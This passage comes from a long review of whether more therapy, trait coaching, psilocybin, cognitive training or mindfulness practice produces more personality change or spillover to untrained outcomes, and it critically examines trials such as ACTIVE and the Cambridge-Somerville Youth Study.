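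The timing fits this explanation. On the session curve for symptoms, half of patients have improved by session 8, which in weekly therapy falls within the same two months as most of the trait change. Symptom and trait questionnaires also overlap. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige et al., 2023) used a standard trait questionnaire that normally counts an item about depression toward neuroticism. The study left this item out because its depressed patients' answers to it barely correlated with their answers to the other items.

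The line between symptom and trait may not be sharp for neuroticism. Weiss and colleagues describe it as close to the emotional core of depression and as what anxiety and depressive disorders have in common. On that view, a lasting fall in neuroticism is hard to tell apart from successful treatment, which makes it a poor example of spillover. Changes in agreeableness or conscientiousness are better examples, but they were much smaller.

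Researchers could test the explanation by measuring symptoms and traits together at several points and checking whether change in one accounts for change in the other. Roberts found too few studies with such data. Olaru and colleagues mention one, which followed patients with substance use problems over 28 weeks that included a four-week program. Their clinical symptoms and traits both changed a lot and quickly during the program. This would be expected if the trait scores changed because the symptoms did, but also if the program changed both.

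Roberts and his co-authors therefore relied on three indirect tests, and he grants that none is definitive. In experiments with a control group, people who received the intervention changed more than those who did not. This makes it unlikely that time alone explains the change, or that people entered the study at a low point and drifted back toward their average. It is much weaker evidence against the symptom explanation, because treated patients also lose more symptoms than untreated ones.

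A review by Chow and colleagues, described in W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, shows why control groups matter. It found that being in therapy went with rising neuroticism and falling conscientiousness, the opposite of what Roberts and colleagues found. One possible reason is that people enter therapy when their lives are getting worse. Therapy will seem to harm people if a study first measures them before the decline, and to help them if it first measures them at their lowest point, whatever the therapist does.

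The long-term follow-ups are more persuasive, but they have a similar weakness. Trait changes outlasted the therapy, persisting for well over a year with no sign of fading. But a patient who recovered and stayed well would also keep the higher score if depression had only temporarily distorted the earlier one. To show that a trait has moved beyond its original level, researchers would need to measure people before they fall ill.

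The best evidence comes from interventions with people who had no disorder. Their personality traits also changed, which relief from depression can hardly explain. Jarrett cautions that there were few such studies and that most were short, so they don't settle whether therapy gives patients new traits or restores old ones.

Almost all the data in the meta-analysis came from patients describing themselves, and therapy may teach people to describe themselves more kindly. Ratings by friends would avoid that bias, but they wouldn't fully rule out the possibility that the apparent change in personality is really a change in symptoms, since a depressed person is likely to seem withdrawn to friends as well.

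*Zurich patients after six months*

Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months*, followed patients at a private psychotherapy centre in Zurich. Of the 165 who completed the first questionnaires, only 47 were still in therapy after six months. Most of the others had needed just a few sessions. The patients themselves decided how long to stay in therapy, and the researchers measured traits again only in the 47 who stayed, so the study has no follow-up trait scores for those who had shorter treatment.

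Hengartner and colleagues report remarkably high stability in personality traits, by which they partly mean that patients tended to keep their rank order. Patients who were more neurotic than the others at the start were usually still more neurotic at the end. Correlations between the two measurements ranged from 0.65 for neuroticism to 0.85 for openness. These correlations are compatible with a large effect of therapy, because the correlation would be 1 if every patient's neuroticism fell by exactly one point.

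The other meaning is that the averages moved little:

| Trait | Size of change over six months (d) |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.28, lower |
| Openness | 0.28, higher |
| Extraversion | 0.23, higher |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18, higher (not significant) |
| Agreeableness | 0.10, higher (not significant) |

These changes are slightly smaller than the average in the meta-analysis. About 60% of the patients had no psychiatric diagnosis, so they had less room to improve. There was also no control group, so it is unknown how much of the change came from therapy.

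The study measured both symptoms and traits. If trait scores merely followed symptoms, patients whose symptoms improved most should also have had the largest falls in neuroticism, but the correlation between the two changes was only 0.24. With so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.5, so there may be no relationship or a fairly strong one. Hengartner and colleagues also cite earlier trials in which trait change in depressed patients was mostly independent of their depressive symptoms. Symptom improvement therefore probably doesn't explain all of the trait change, but nobody has measured how much it does explain.

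### Programs that train a chosen trait

Some programs directly target one of the Big Five personality traits. In these programs, spillover would be change in the other four.

*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which some participants were randomly assigned to set goals that fitted the traits they wanted. Goal-setting failed in one experiment but increased change in the desired traits in the other, where participants learned to make concrete plans for when and how to act. Everyone in the goal-setting groups wrote three goals a week, so the experiments could not show whether more goals bring more change.

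Hudson, Briley and colleagues studied 377 students who took on varying numbers of small "challenges" over a 15-week semester. The students filled in a Big Five questionnaire about once a week. At the start, each student chose which traits to work on, two on average. The researchers had prepared 50 challenges for each trait, such as introducing yourself to someone new. Each week, the students accepted one to four challenges and reported how often they had completed the previous week's. A typical student accepted about 27 challenges over the semester and completed each one or two times, for about 40 completions in total.

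The dose is the number of challenges a student completed. Students who completed more increased more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. On the fitted line, a student who completed no extraversion challenges would lose 0.04 standard deviations of extraversion a month, and one who completed 30 would gain 0.05 a month, or 0.17 over the semester. Agreeableness challenges had no clear effect on agreeableness, and students who completed more openness challenges became slightly less open.

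Hudson and colleagues fitted a straight line, which crosses from loss to gain at about one challenge a week. A straight line cannot show a threshold or a plateau, so the crossing is not evidence of a threshold. The count also understates high doses, because a student who did a challenge every day of the week got credit for four completions instead of seven.

Choosing a trait to work on made no difference by itself. Among students who completed the same number of challenges, those who had accepted more declined in every trait except openness. Hudson and colleagues suggest that failing at challenges may have convinced students that they were, for example, less outgoing than they had thought.

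This result should be interpreted cautiously because students who accepted many challenges also completed many. For extraversion, the correlation between the number accepted and the number completed was 0.90, so the estimate for accepting without completing depends on the few students for whom these numbers diverged. When the researchers ignored completion, the number accepted had little overall relationship to growth. Harder challenges did not bring more growth overall either, but students who were already high in a trait tended to pick harder ones, which may have hidden an effect.

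Because students set their own dose, the change in a trait could also have caused the higher dose. Someone who is already becoming more outgoing will find it easier to talk to strangers. The trait scores were also all self-ratings, so students who saw themselves succeed may have concluded that they had changed. To rule this out, Hudson and colleagues propose a trial with placebo challenges, which should have no effect on the trait.

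*Growth in the traits nobody trained*

Hudson and colleagues found that completing challenges for one trait rarely predicted growth in another. Completing extraversion challenges, for example, predicted growth in extraversion but in none of the other four traits. The two exceptions were that students who completed more agreeableness challenges also grew more in extraversion (0.03 standard deviations a month for each standard deviation of dose) and in conscientiousness (0.04). The effect on conscientiousness is as large as the effects that extraversion and conscientiousness challenges had on the traits they targeted.

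The exceptions may be chance. Testing five kinds of challenge on four untrained traits each gives 20 tests. If there were no spillover and the tests were independent, two or more would still come out positive about a quarter of the time. Hudson and colleagues point out that acting kindly requires meeting people, which could explain the growth in extraversion. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also tend to occur together, but conscientiousness challenges did not make students more agreeable.

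When the researchers tested whether agreeableness challenges affect extraversion, they held growth in agreeableness constant. This isolates the direct effect of the challenges, but it excludes any spillover that would occur if becoming more agreeable itself makes people more outgoing. The study is therefore good evidence against large direct spillover at a dose of two or three small actions a week, but weaker evidence about spillover in general.

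*Three months with a phone coach*

Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a more intensive program in a randomized trial with 1,523 adults. Each participant chose one trait to raise or lower, and for three months a chatbot on their phone gave them tasks, information and feedback. Participants talked to the chatbot twice a day (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024, *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*). The trial excluded people in psychotherapy or psychiatric treatment and screened for mental health problems, so recovery from depression is unlikely to explain its results.

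Participants who received the coaching reported more change in their chosen trait than the control group did, and the change was still there three months later. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed smaller changes, but only in people who wanted more of a trait. They did not notice a change in people who wanted to become less anxious or irritable, the most common goal, although those people reported one.

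The trial provides little evidence about dose. The control group waited only one month before starting the same coaching, so the randomized comparison is between one month of coaching and none. Nobody was randomly assigned to stop after one month while others continued to three. Many participants also left, and Olaru and colleagues could use data from only 552 of the 1,523 because the rest had not filled in the questionnaire at the end of the program.

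Allemand and colleagues used weekly ratings to look for a dose effect within individual participants. Participants rated, among other things, how much they had drawn on their strengths, gained insight and practised new behavior. When a participant's score on this measure rose, their extraversion or emotional stability tended to be higher the following week. However, this measure reflects how well participants thought the program was going, and a person in a good week may rate everything higher.

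Change was uneven even within the chosen trait. Each Big Five trait has narrower parts, called facets. Olaru and colleagues found that people who trained extraversion became much more sociable but changed little in its other facets. Those who trained conscientiousness became moderately more productive and organized.

The most important question here is what happened to the four traits that a participant had not chosen. Olaru and colleagues and Allemand and colleagues do not address it in their summaries of the trial's results, which describe change only in the chosen trait.

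Olaru and colleagues' analysis would tend to hide any effect of training one trait on another, because it compared people who trained extraversion with people who trained a different trait. If the first group gained 0.4 points of extraversion and the second gained 0.1 as a side effect of working on conscientiousness, the analysis would report an effect of 0.3 and leave out the 0.1 of spillover. The same applies to an earlier two-week coaching program by text message, in which people chose to work on self-discipline or openness to action, and each group gained more in its chosen trait than the other group did. Such comparisons show that training mostly affects the targeted trait, but they can't rule out effects on other traits.

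### Two strong doses or six weeks of pills

Behavioral programs combine many parts, and *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion* notes that researchers may be unable to restrict people to one part of a psychological treatment, whereas they can strictly control a drug. Weiss and colleagues compared two drug treatments with very different dosing schedules. One was psilocybin, the psychedelic compound in certain mushrooms, which patients took twice. The other was escitalopram, a common antidepressant, which patients took every day for six weeks.

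The trial randomly assigned 59 patients with moderate to severe depression to psilocybin or the antidepressant escitalopram. The psilocybin group took 25 milligrams in each of two sessions three weeks apart, and placebo capsules on other days. The escitalopram group took 10 milligrams a day for three weeks and 20 milligrams a day for the next three. They also had two sessions with only 1 milligram of psilocybin, so that both groups went through the same routine. Both groups received psychological support over 11 sessions.

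Neither treatment aimed at personality, so the changes are spillover, with the same doubt about neuroticism as before. The table gives the average change from the start of the trial, in points on the questionnaires:

| Trait | Psilocybin, week 6 | Psilocybin, month 6 | Escitalopram, week 6 | Escitalopram, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.54 | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
| Disagreeableness | −0.47 | −0.41 | −0.26 | not significant |
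| Introversion | −0.38 | not significant | −0.20 (not significant) | not significant |
| Openness | +0.23 | not significant | +0.28 | not significant |
| Impulsivity | −0.40 | not measured | −0.35 | not measured |

The paper's text also gives −0.63 for neuroticism after psilocybin, but −0.54 matches the averages it reports. "Month 6" means six months after the week 6 measurement.

Weiss and colleagues compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference in any trait, and no difference exceeded d = 0.20. The psilocybin column has more significant changes, but a change can be significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other even when the two are nearly the same size. The results therefore don't show that two intense experiences changed personality more than 42 days of pills, though Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect a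 meaningful difference.

The results at month 6 are even less certain. Only 46 patients answered, some had other treatment in the meantime, and an administrative error left seven questions out of the main personality questionnaire. In both groups, average openness was slightly higher at month 6 than at week 6, but the gain since the start was no longer significant by the stricter standard Weiss and colleagues used for the later measurement. A change that was not significant at month 6 had therefore not necessarily disappeared.

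Patients' expectations also complicate the comparison. Those who expected more from escitalopram had larger falls in neuroticism while taking it, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that the fall would not have been significant without that expectation. They found no such relationship for psilocybin. Most patients could probably guess which treatment they had received, since 25 milligrams of psilocybin has obvious mental effects and 1 milligram does not.

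The trial gives no reason to think that concentrating a treatment into two days produces more or less trait change than spreading it over six weeks. It cannot separate the effects of intensity and quantity, because the groups took different drugs. The psychological support, which was the same in both groups, may have caused some of the change. Weiss and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the increase in openness, since antidepressants alone don't usually raise that trait.

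To find a dose-response curve for psilocybin, researchers would have to vary the size or number of doses and keep everything else the same. Comparing separate studies is not a substitute. Irrmischer, Puxty and colleagues (2025), in *Moderating factors in psilocybin-assisted treatment affecting mood and personality*, found that neuroticism was still lower three months after a single 25-milligram dose with therapy. But participants had signed up on their own initiative, only 34 of the 83 completed the final personality questionnaire, and there was no control group. In an earlier psilocybin trial, in which everyone knew what they were taking, extraversion changed by d = 0.72, compared with 0.27 in the trial by Weiss and colleagues. The earlier trial's patients were more severely depressed and may have had higher hopes for the treatment, and either difference could produce the whole gap without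 any difference in dose.

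## Hours of cognitive and mindfulness training

In training programs, researchers can set the number of days and the minutes per day, and a computer can record how much each person actually practised. Training also targets a much narrower task than therapy does, so it is easier to tell the effect on that task from spillover.

Psychologists call improvement on untrained tasks near transfer if the tasks closely resemble the trained one, such as another memory test after memory training, and far transfer if they do not, such as a reasoning test. More practice nearly always improves performance on the trained task, but it is much less clear that it increases transfer.

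### Working memory and reasoning

In 2008, Jaeggi and colleagues reported that far transfer grows with practice. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, they assigned people to 8, 12, 17 or 19 days of working-memory training, or to untrained control groups. The training task was the dual n-back, in which people watch squares appear on a grid while hearing letters, and have to notice when a square or a letter matches the one from n steps earlier. The program adjusted the difficulty to each person's performance. Training took about 25 minutes a day, so the four doses came to about 3.3, 5, 7.1 and 7.9 hours.

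The people who trained got better at the n-back. They also did better than the controls on digit span, a test of how many digits someone can repeat, and on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Training explained 17% of the variance in digit span and 7% in reasoning, or roughly d = 0.9 and d = 0.55 for two groups of equal size. The effect was smaller for reasoning, which is further from the trained task, but still large for a few hours of practice. People who trained for more days gained more in reasoning.

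The design leaves other explanations open. Someone who trained for 19 days may expect to have improved more than someone who trained for 8, and may try harder on the final test. Expectation could therefore produce a dose-response curve by itself. The control groups do not rule this out, because they did nothing between the two rounds of tests and so did not share the trained groups' expectations. Participants also took one of two different reasoning tests, so a difference between training lengths could partly be a difference between tests.

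*No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) criticized many training studies for using untrained control groups and for measuring each ability with a single test. In its trial, one group of young adults completed 20 sessions of dual n-back, a second practised a visual search program that also adapted to the user's performance, and a third did not practise. The visual search group served as a placebo group because its members put in similar effort and had similar reasons to expect a benefit. Fluid intelligence did not improve in any group.

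*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports a similar trial with the same result. Young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 20 sessions of a task in which they tracked moving objects, or no training. Both trained groups improved substantially on the task they practiced and kept that improvement for at least six months. But neither improved more than the untrained group on any other measure, including reading, processing speed, standard intelligence tests and other tests of working memory.

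These two trials used twenty sessions, slightly more than the longest course in Jaeggi's study. If reasoning improved with each extra day, they should have found the largest gain. They are good evidence against a curve that rises between 8 and 19 days, but they don't rule out an effect at a much higher dose, such as a year of daily practice.

Near transfer is more common, though not guaranteed. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on complex span tasks, which require them to remember items while doing something else. The trainees got better at similar tasks with different materials, but their fluid intelligence did not improve. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance*, a study of children, reports that a meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and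 Hulme also found increased working memory capacity immediately after training. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) write in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to other cognitive abilities or to everyday functioning.

Defenders of far transfer can reply that transfer depends on how much a person improves during training, and that hours are only a rough guide to that improvement. Jaeggi and colleagues argued similarly in a later study with children. The trained children as a group did no better on fluid intelligence than the controls. But when the researchers split them at the median by improvement on the training task, the half that improved more did better than both the other half and the controls.

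But improvement during training is an outcome, so sorting children by it does not show what a larger dose would do. Suppose the training has no effect on reasoning, and half of all children are keen and half are bored. Keen children improve a lot at the game and gain 3 points when they retake the reasoning test, because they try harder the second time. Bored children improve little at the game and gain nothing on the retest. The trained and control groups both gain 1.5 points on average, so comparing them shows no benefit from training. But splitting the trained group by progress in the game gives one half that gained 3 points and another that gained 0, which looks like transfer in the children who learned the game. The study of children that cites this result reports no transfer in either half when its own trainees were split the same way, although it warns that the two programs differed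 in length and in how much the children enjoyed them.

In the better-controlled trials of working-memory training, the dose-response curve for the trained task differed from the curves for other abilities. Participants improved at the trained task and kept their gains, but near transfer appeared in only some trials, and reasoning did not improve even after 20 sessions.

### Ten sessions, with or without boosters

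Young adults may have little room to improve, and a few weeks may be too short for spillover to show in daily life. The Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE) trial avoids both limits. It enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance records to follow most of them for two decades.

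The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of training or to a control group that had no contact with trainers. Memory training taught techniques for remembering words and texts. Reasoning training taught people to solve problems that follow a pattern, such as a series. Speed training, done on a computer, gave people less and less time to find and identify objects. *Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?* defines a participant's score on each speed task as the shortest display time at which they answered correctly 75% of the time. Each kind of training had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks, or 10 to 12.5 hours in total.

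ACTIVE also varied the dose by randomly offering booster sessions to some of the people who had completed at least 8 of the 10 initial sessions. Those selected could attend up to four boosters about 11 months after the start and up to four more at 35 months. Eight 75-minute boosters add 10 hours, which nearly doubles the dose, but they also spread the training over three years instead of six weeks. Any benefit from boosters could therefore come from the extra hours or from the spacing.

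Immediately after training, 87% of the speed group had reliably improved in the ability they had trained, compared with 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group. Ten years later, the speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage in their trained abilities.

The effects on daily life did not follow this pattern. *Alzheimer's disease prevention* reports that after ten years, all three training groups had declined less in everyday activities than the controls. This included the memory group, whose advantage in memory had not lasted. Perhaps a temporary gain in memory helped people keep up habits that protected them later. But participants rated their own daily functioning, and the controls had never met a trainer, so people who remembered taking a memory course may have described themselves as more capable.

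*Dementia after ten and twenty years*

Dementia is a better test of far transfer because it depends less on how people see themselves. After ten years, the speed group had a lower rate of dementia than the control group, with a hazard ratio of 0.71, according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. This means that, among people who could still develop dementia, the speed group developed it at a 29% lower rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.998, so the result was only just significant. The analysis relied on interviews and test scores to decide who had dementia.

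Coe and colleagues add that in the ten-year analysis, each additional session of speed training was associated with a lower risk of dementia. Participants partly determined how many sessions they attended, so this association may not be a dose-response effect. Someone in the earliest stages of dementia may find the training frustrating or forget to come, and would then have both fewer sessions and a higher risk, even if the training did nothing.

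For the 20-year follow-up, Coe and colleagues looked for dementia diagnoses through the end of 2019 in the records of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. This let them keep following people who had left the study. They included 2,021 participants, 72% of the original group, and excluded the rest mainly because the records were incomplete for people who had chosen private Medicare plans. More than three quarters of the participants died during the 20 years.

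| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against no training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| Memory, everyone | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning, everyone | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Memory with boosters | 123 of 271 (45%) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) |
| Memory without boosters | 79 of 185 (43%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.06) |
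| Reasoning with boosters | 119 of 264 (45%) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| Reasoning without boosters | 76 of 185 (41%) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |
| Speed with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

These hazard ratios are adjusted for age, health and other characteristics at the start. None of the three kinds of training significantly lowered the rate of dementia among all the people assigned to it. Their hazard ratios were almost identical, although the share of people who improved in the trained ability ranged from 26% to 87%. If the training did delay dementia a little, the delay was not visibly related to how well people had learned the trained skill.

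Speed training with boosters was the only combination with a significant result after adjustment. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reports that 40% of this group were diagnosed with dementia, against 49% of the control group, and describes this as a 25% reduction in incidence. Although 40% is only 18% lower than 49%, the 25% comes from the hazard ratio of 0.75, which compares rates of diagnosis over time and need not match the difference in the final shares.

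Without adjustment, reasoning training with boosters also had a significantly lower rate than no training (0.79, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.98), but Coe and colleagues write that memory and reasoning training were not significant in any of their analyses. Their text also describes the main result, a hazard ratio of 0.74, as adjusted, while the full results list 0.74 as unadjusted and 0.75 as adjusted. That difference is trivial, but the reasoning result weakens the contrast between speed training and the other types.

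*How far boosters explain the difference*

The comparison between boosted participants and the control group is not fully randomized, because the boosted group contains only people who had completed at least eight sessions, while the control group also includes people who would have dropped out. In the speed group, 47 of 512 people missed the attendance requirement, and 26 of them (55%) later received a dementia diagnosis. If the control group contained the same proportion of such people, with the same risk, removing them would lower its share of diagnoses from 48.7% to about 48.0%. Selection by attendance can therefore explain only a little of the gap.

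The fairest test of the extra dose compares eligible people in the speed group who were assigned boosters with those who were not. The hazard ratio was 0.81, with a borderline interval of 0.66 to 1.00. The apparent benefit is smaller than the contrast between 0.75 and 1.01 in the table suggests. The same comparison gave 0.95 for memory and 0.91 for reasoning, with no effect well inside both intervals.

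These results don't show that boosters work only for speed training. A rough calculation from the intervals puts the gap between 0.81 for speed and 0.95 for memory at about one standard error, which often occurs by chance. Coe and colleagues compared nine groups with the controls. A hazard ratio of 0.75 with this interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, but a standard correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.006. The study's preregistration, the public plan that researchers file before an analysis, did not mention boosters. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight and correctly point out that boosters were part of ACTIVE's design from the beginning, but readers still can't tell how many ways of dividing the sample the researchers considered.

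The trial is too small to show whether the effect of speed training has a threshold or follows a straight line. A threshold would fit the results, which show no apparent effect after ten sessions and a clear one after up to eighteen. A straight line fits them too. If each session lowered the logarithm of the hazard by the same amount and 18 sessions brought the hazard ratio to 0.75, ten sessions would bring it to 0.85, which is within the interval for speed training without boosters (0.81 to 1.27).

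Coe and colleagues suggest that boosters may have worked because they added practice, or because the speed program kept getting harder as people improved. They also think speed training may differ from the other programs because it gave no explicit strategies and trained a skill that people use without thinking. These explanations are plausible but untested. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in the company that sells the speed program.

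Other outcomes give the speed program some support. Participants had fewer at-fault car collisions in the six years after the training started, and those who attended more boosters kept driving more regularly. But driving depends on quick visual attention, so it is closer to the trained task than dementia is.

In ACTIVE, the target effect and the spillover responded differently to the dose of memory and reasoning training. Ten sessions improved the two trained abilities by very different amounts, but neither ten sessions nor the boosters clearly changed dementia risk. Ten sessions of speed training produced a large and lasting gain in the trained skill, but dementia risk was lower only with boosters. If that result is real, spillover needs a higher dose than the target effect does.

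### Minutes of mindfulness

Mindfulness programs teach people to pay attention to the present moment without judging it. The standard courses last eight weeks, with a weekly group session of two to two and a half hours and 40 to 60 minutes of practice a day at home. Someone who attends every session and does all the home practice spends at least 50 hours, several times the dose in the working-memory studies.

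Mindfulness programs directly target mindfulness, which researchers measure by asking people how often they notice their thoughts and sensations. For healthy volunteers, a reduction in depression, anxiety or stress counts as spillover. The classification is less clear for patients who take a course to relieve their depression.

In 2020, Strohmaier used meta-regression, as Cuijpers and colleagues did for therapy, to compare doses across 203 randomized trials with 15,971 participants. She tested 15 measures of dose, including the number of sessions, hours with a teacher, sessions per week, and recommended and actual practice.

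Some of these doses predicted mindfulness at the end of the program. In trials whose control groups received no training, each additional hour a week with a teacher was associated with an effect 0.21 standard deviations larger, each additional session a week with one 0.90 larger, and each additional hour of actual use with one 0.013 larger. These results are uncertain. Only 56 studies had data on actual use, and that relationship was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The relationship with sessions per week appeared only in the studies with a higher risk of bias.

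For depression, anxiety and stress, no measure of dose predicted the size of the effect at the end of the program. This is possibly because most participants were healthy and had few symptoms to reduce, though Strohmaier also found no relationship in 27 studies of people with depression. Results one to four months later showed no consistent pattern. In one, longer recommended home practice was associated with more depression, but the association disappeared after correction.

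Later meta-analyses mostly agree about symptoms. In *Effects of mindfulness-based interventions on perceived stress among non-clinical adults* (2026), longer programs did not reduce stress more than shorter ones. *The effects of mindfulness-based interventions* found that total hours did not predict depression, anxiety or fatigue in cancer patients. The evidence on mindfulness itself is less consistent. In *New Evidence in the Booming Field of Online Mindfulness*, online programs with more sessions had slightly smaller effects on mindfulness (0.01 per session), the opposite of what Strohmaier's results would suggest.

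*Why the curves might be flat*

Comparisons across trials may miss a real dose effect. Bowles, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being*, point out that a course has many parts, including teaching and group discussion, so a small difference in daily practice may barely change its overall effect. They also cite a meta-analysis by Parsons and colleagues, in which people who reported more home practice had better outcomes (r = 0.26, or about 7% of the variance). But people who feel that meditation helps them are likely to practise more, which may explain part of the correlation.

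The benefit may also come largely from something other than practice. *Rapid Review and Meta-Meta-Analysis of Self-Guided Interventions* gives Strohmaier's average effects for two kinds of control group:

| Outcome | Against no active treatment (d) | Against another activity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Anxiety | −0.49 | −0.16 |
| Stress | −0.73 | −0.32 |

The effect on depression and anxiety was only a third as large against an active control group. The two columns come from different sets of trials, and some of the alternative activities may themselves have helped, so the comparison does not prove that two thirds of the benefit comes from attention, company or expectation. If a large part does, adding minutes of meditation would change the total benefit very little.

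*Trials that assigned the minutes*

Randomly assigning practice time removes the problem that satisfied people practise more. In *Effects of length of mindfulness practice on mindfulness, depression, anxiety and stress*, Strohmaier, Jones and Cane randomly assigned 71 healthy adults with little or no meditation experience to three groups. One group listened to four 20-minute practices over two weeks, another to four 5-minute practices, and a control group to extracts from an audiobook about the history of the earth. The researchers filled the rest of each practice session with the audiobook so that everyone listened for 25 minutes, and asked participants not to meditate at home.

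Both meditation groups improved more than the controls on mindfulness, depression, anxiety and stress. Strohmaier and colleagues had predicted that longer practice would work better, but the 5-minute group improved more than the longer-practice group in mindfulness (d = 2.17) and stress (d = 1.18). They suggest that beginners' minds wander during long practices, especially without a teacher to talk to. Long practice may well be discouraging at first, but the size of the difference is hard to believe. If d = 2.17 is the gap between the groups in ordinary standard deviations, the average person in the short group scored higher in mindfulness than about 98% of the long group, after a total of 20 minutes of meditation compared with 80. The result is stronger evidence that longer sessions have no large advantage for beginners than it is that longer sessions do harm.

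Fincham, Mavor and Dritschel (2023), in *Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Duration and Type on Well-being*, tested larger doses. They randomly assigned people to sitting or moving meditation for about 10 or about 30 minutes a day over two weeks, which comes to 2.3 or 7 hours if they did every session. Among the 161 people who completed the study, well-being and mindfulness rose and distress fell in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. Because everyone meditated, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from meditation. With about 80 people at each dose, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.44, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit of longer practice.

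According to Bowles and colleagues, four experiments had varied session length by 2025, and most found no dose effect on mental health or well-being. Each compared only two lengths, between 5 and 30 minutes, and none lasted longer than two weeks of daily practice. The results are consistent with a benefit that rises quickly and levels off within minutes, one that grows so slowly it would take months to detect, or one that has little to do with meditation.

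In mindfulness programs, the effect of dose depends on how researchers vary it. Across trials, mindfulness rose somewhat with more teaching and more frequent sessions, but depression, anxiety and stress did not fall further, so the target effect seems to grow with dose while the spillover does not. In the randomized trials of session length, neither changed with dose, except in Strohmaier's small experiment, where both were better at the lower dose. None of this evidence shows spillover growing more reliably with dose than the target effect.

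Bowles and colleagues designed a larger trial to test the dose-response curve directly. It randomly assigns at least 688 healthy adults to meditate for 4, 10, 20 or 30 minutes a day for 28 days, or about 2 to 14 hours in total. Comparing four doses lets the researchers see whether well-being rises steadily or levels off. Recruitment began in May 2024, but they paused it after about six weeks because many sign-ups were fraudulent. They expected to publish results by March 2026. A smaller trial, registered as Veeva's *healthy minds program app dosage*, compares 5 and 15 minutes a day on a meditation app in 92 people with raised depression or anxiety scores, who have more room to improve.

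Bowles and colleagues also predict that people assigned longer meditation will take part less. If so, the groups will differ less in minutes practised than in minutes assigned, and the dose-response curve will look flatter than it is. The researchers therefore plan to analyse the results both by assigned dose and among the people who followed their program.

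## A youth program whose harm grew with its dose

Most dose studies of therapy and training measure improvement rather than the kind of harm measured in research on emergent misalignment. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is a rare human case in which researchers found harm in several areas of life and asked whether it grew with the amount of help. The study was the first randomized experiment in criminology, according to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022). Richard Cabot, a physician at Harvard, founded it in 1935 to test whether a devoted adult friend could keep a boy out of crime.

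### Five years of friendship

Schools, churches, welfare agencies and police suggested boys aged 5 to 13 from poor districts of two towns near Boston. Teachers rated about half of them difficult and half average. Psychologists scored the boys on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched 650 of them in pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would enter the program.

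A counselor visited each treated boy's home an average of twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. Counselors tutored the boys, took them on trips, arranged medical care and advised their parents. They sent almost half of the boys to summer camp. The control boys received no special services. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that the treated boys had received between 2.5 and 8 years of help by the time the program closed in 1945.

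The program aimed to prevent delinquency, so its effect on crime is the target effect, and any effects on drinking, illness or lifespan are spillover. This distinction is imprecise because Cabot also hoped to improve the boys' characters and prospects in general.

In 1942, wartime shortages led the staff to drop 72 pairs, leaving 253. Gottfredson writes that they dropped only treated boys with relatively few needs and kept all the difficult ones. The dropped boys' partners also left the study, but the staff hadn't selected them for having few needs. Suppose 30% of each original group would later turn to crime, but only 15% of the 72 dropped treated boys would. Then 34% of the remaining treated boys would turn to crime, compared with 30% of the remaining controls, even if the program did nothing. Welsh and colleagues list other criteria for dropping boys, including how far a family had moved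 away, so the real bias may have been smaller. The remaining groups differed little on measures taken before the program, but 19 of the 20 differences favored the controls.

### Harm at forty-five

The first two follow-ups found neither benefit nor clear harm. By 1948, 96 of the 325 treated boys and 92 of the 325 controls had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 of the 253 remaining treated men had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 of their matched controls. But the treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total (315 against 344).

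In 1975 and 1976, the criminologist Joan McCord traced 480 of the 506 men, who were then about 45. She concluded in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) that the program had negative side effects on crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. Two thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire still thought it had helped them.

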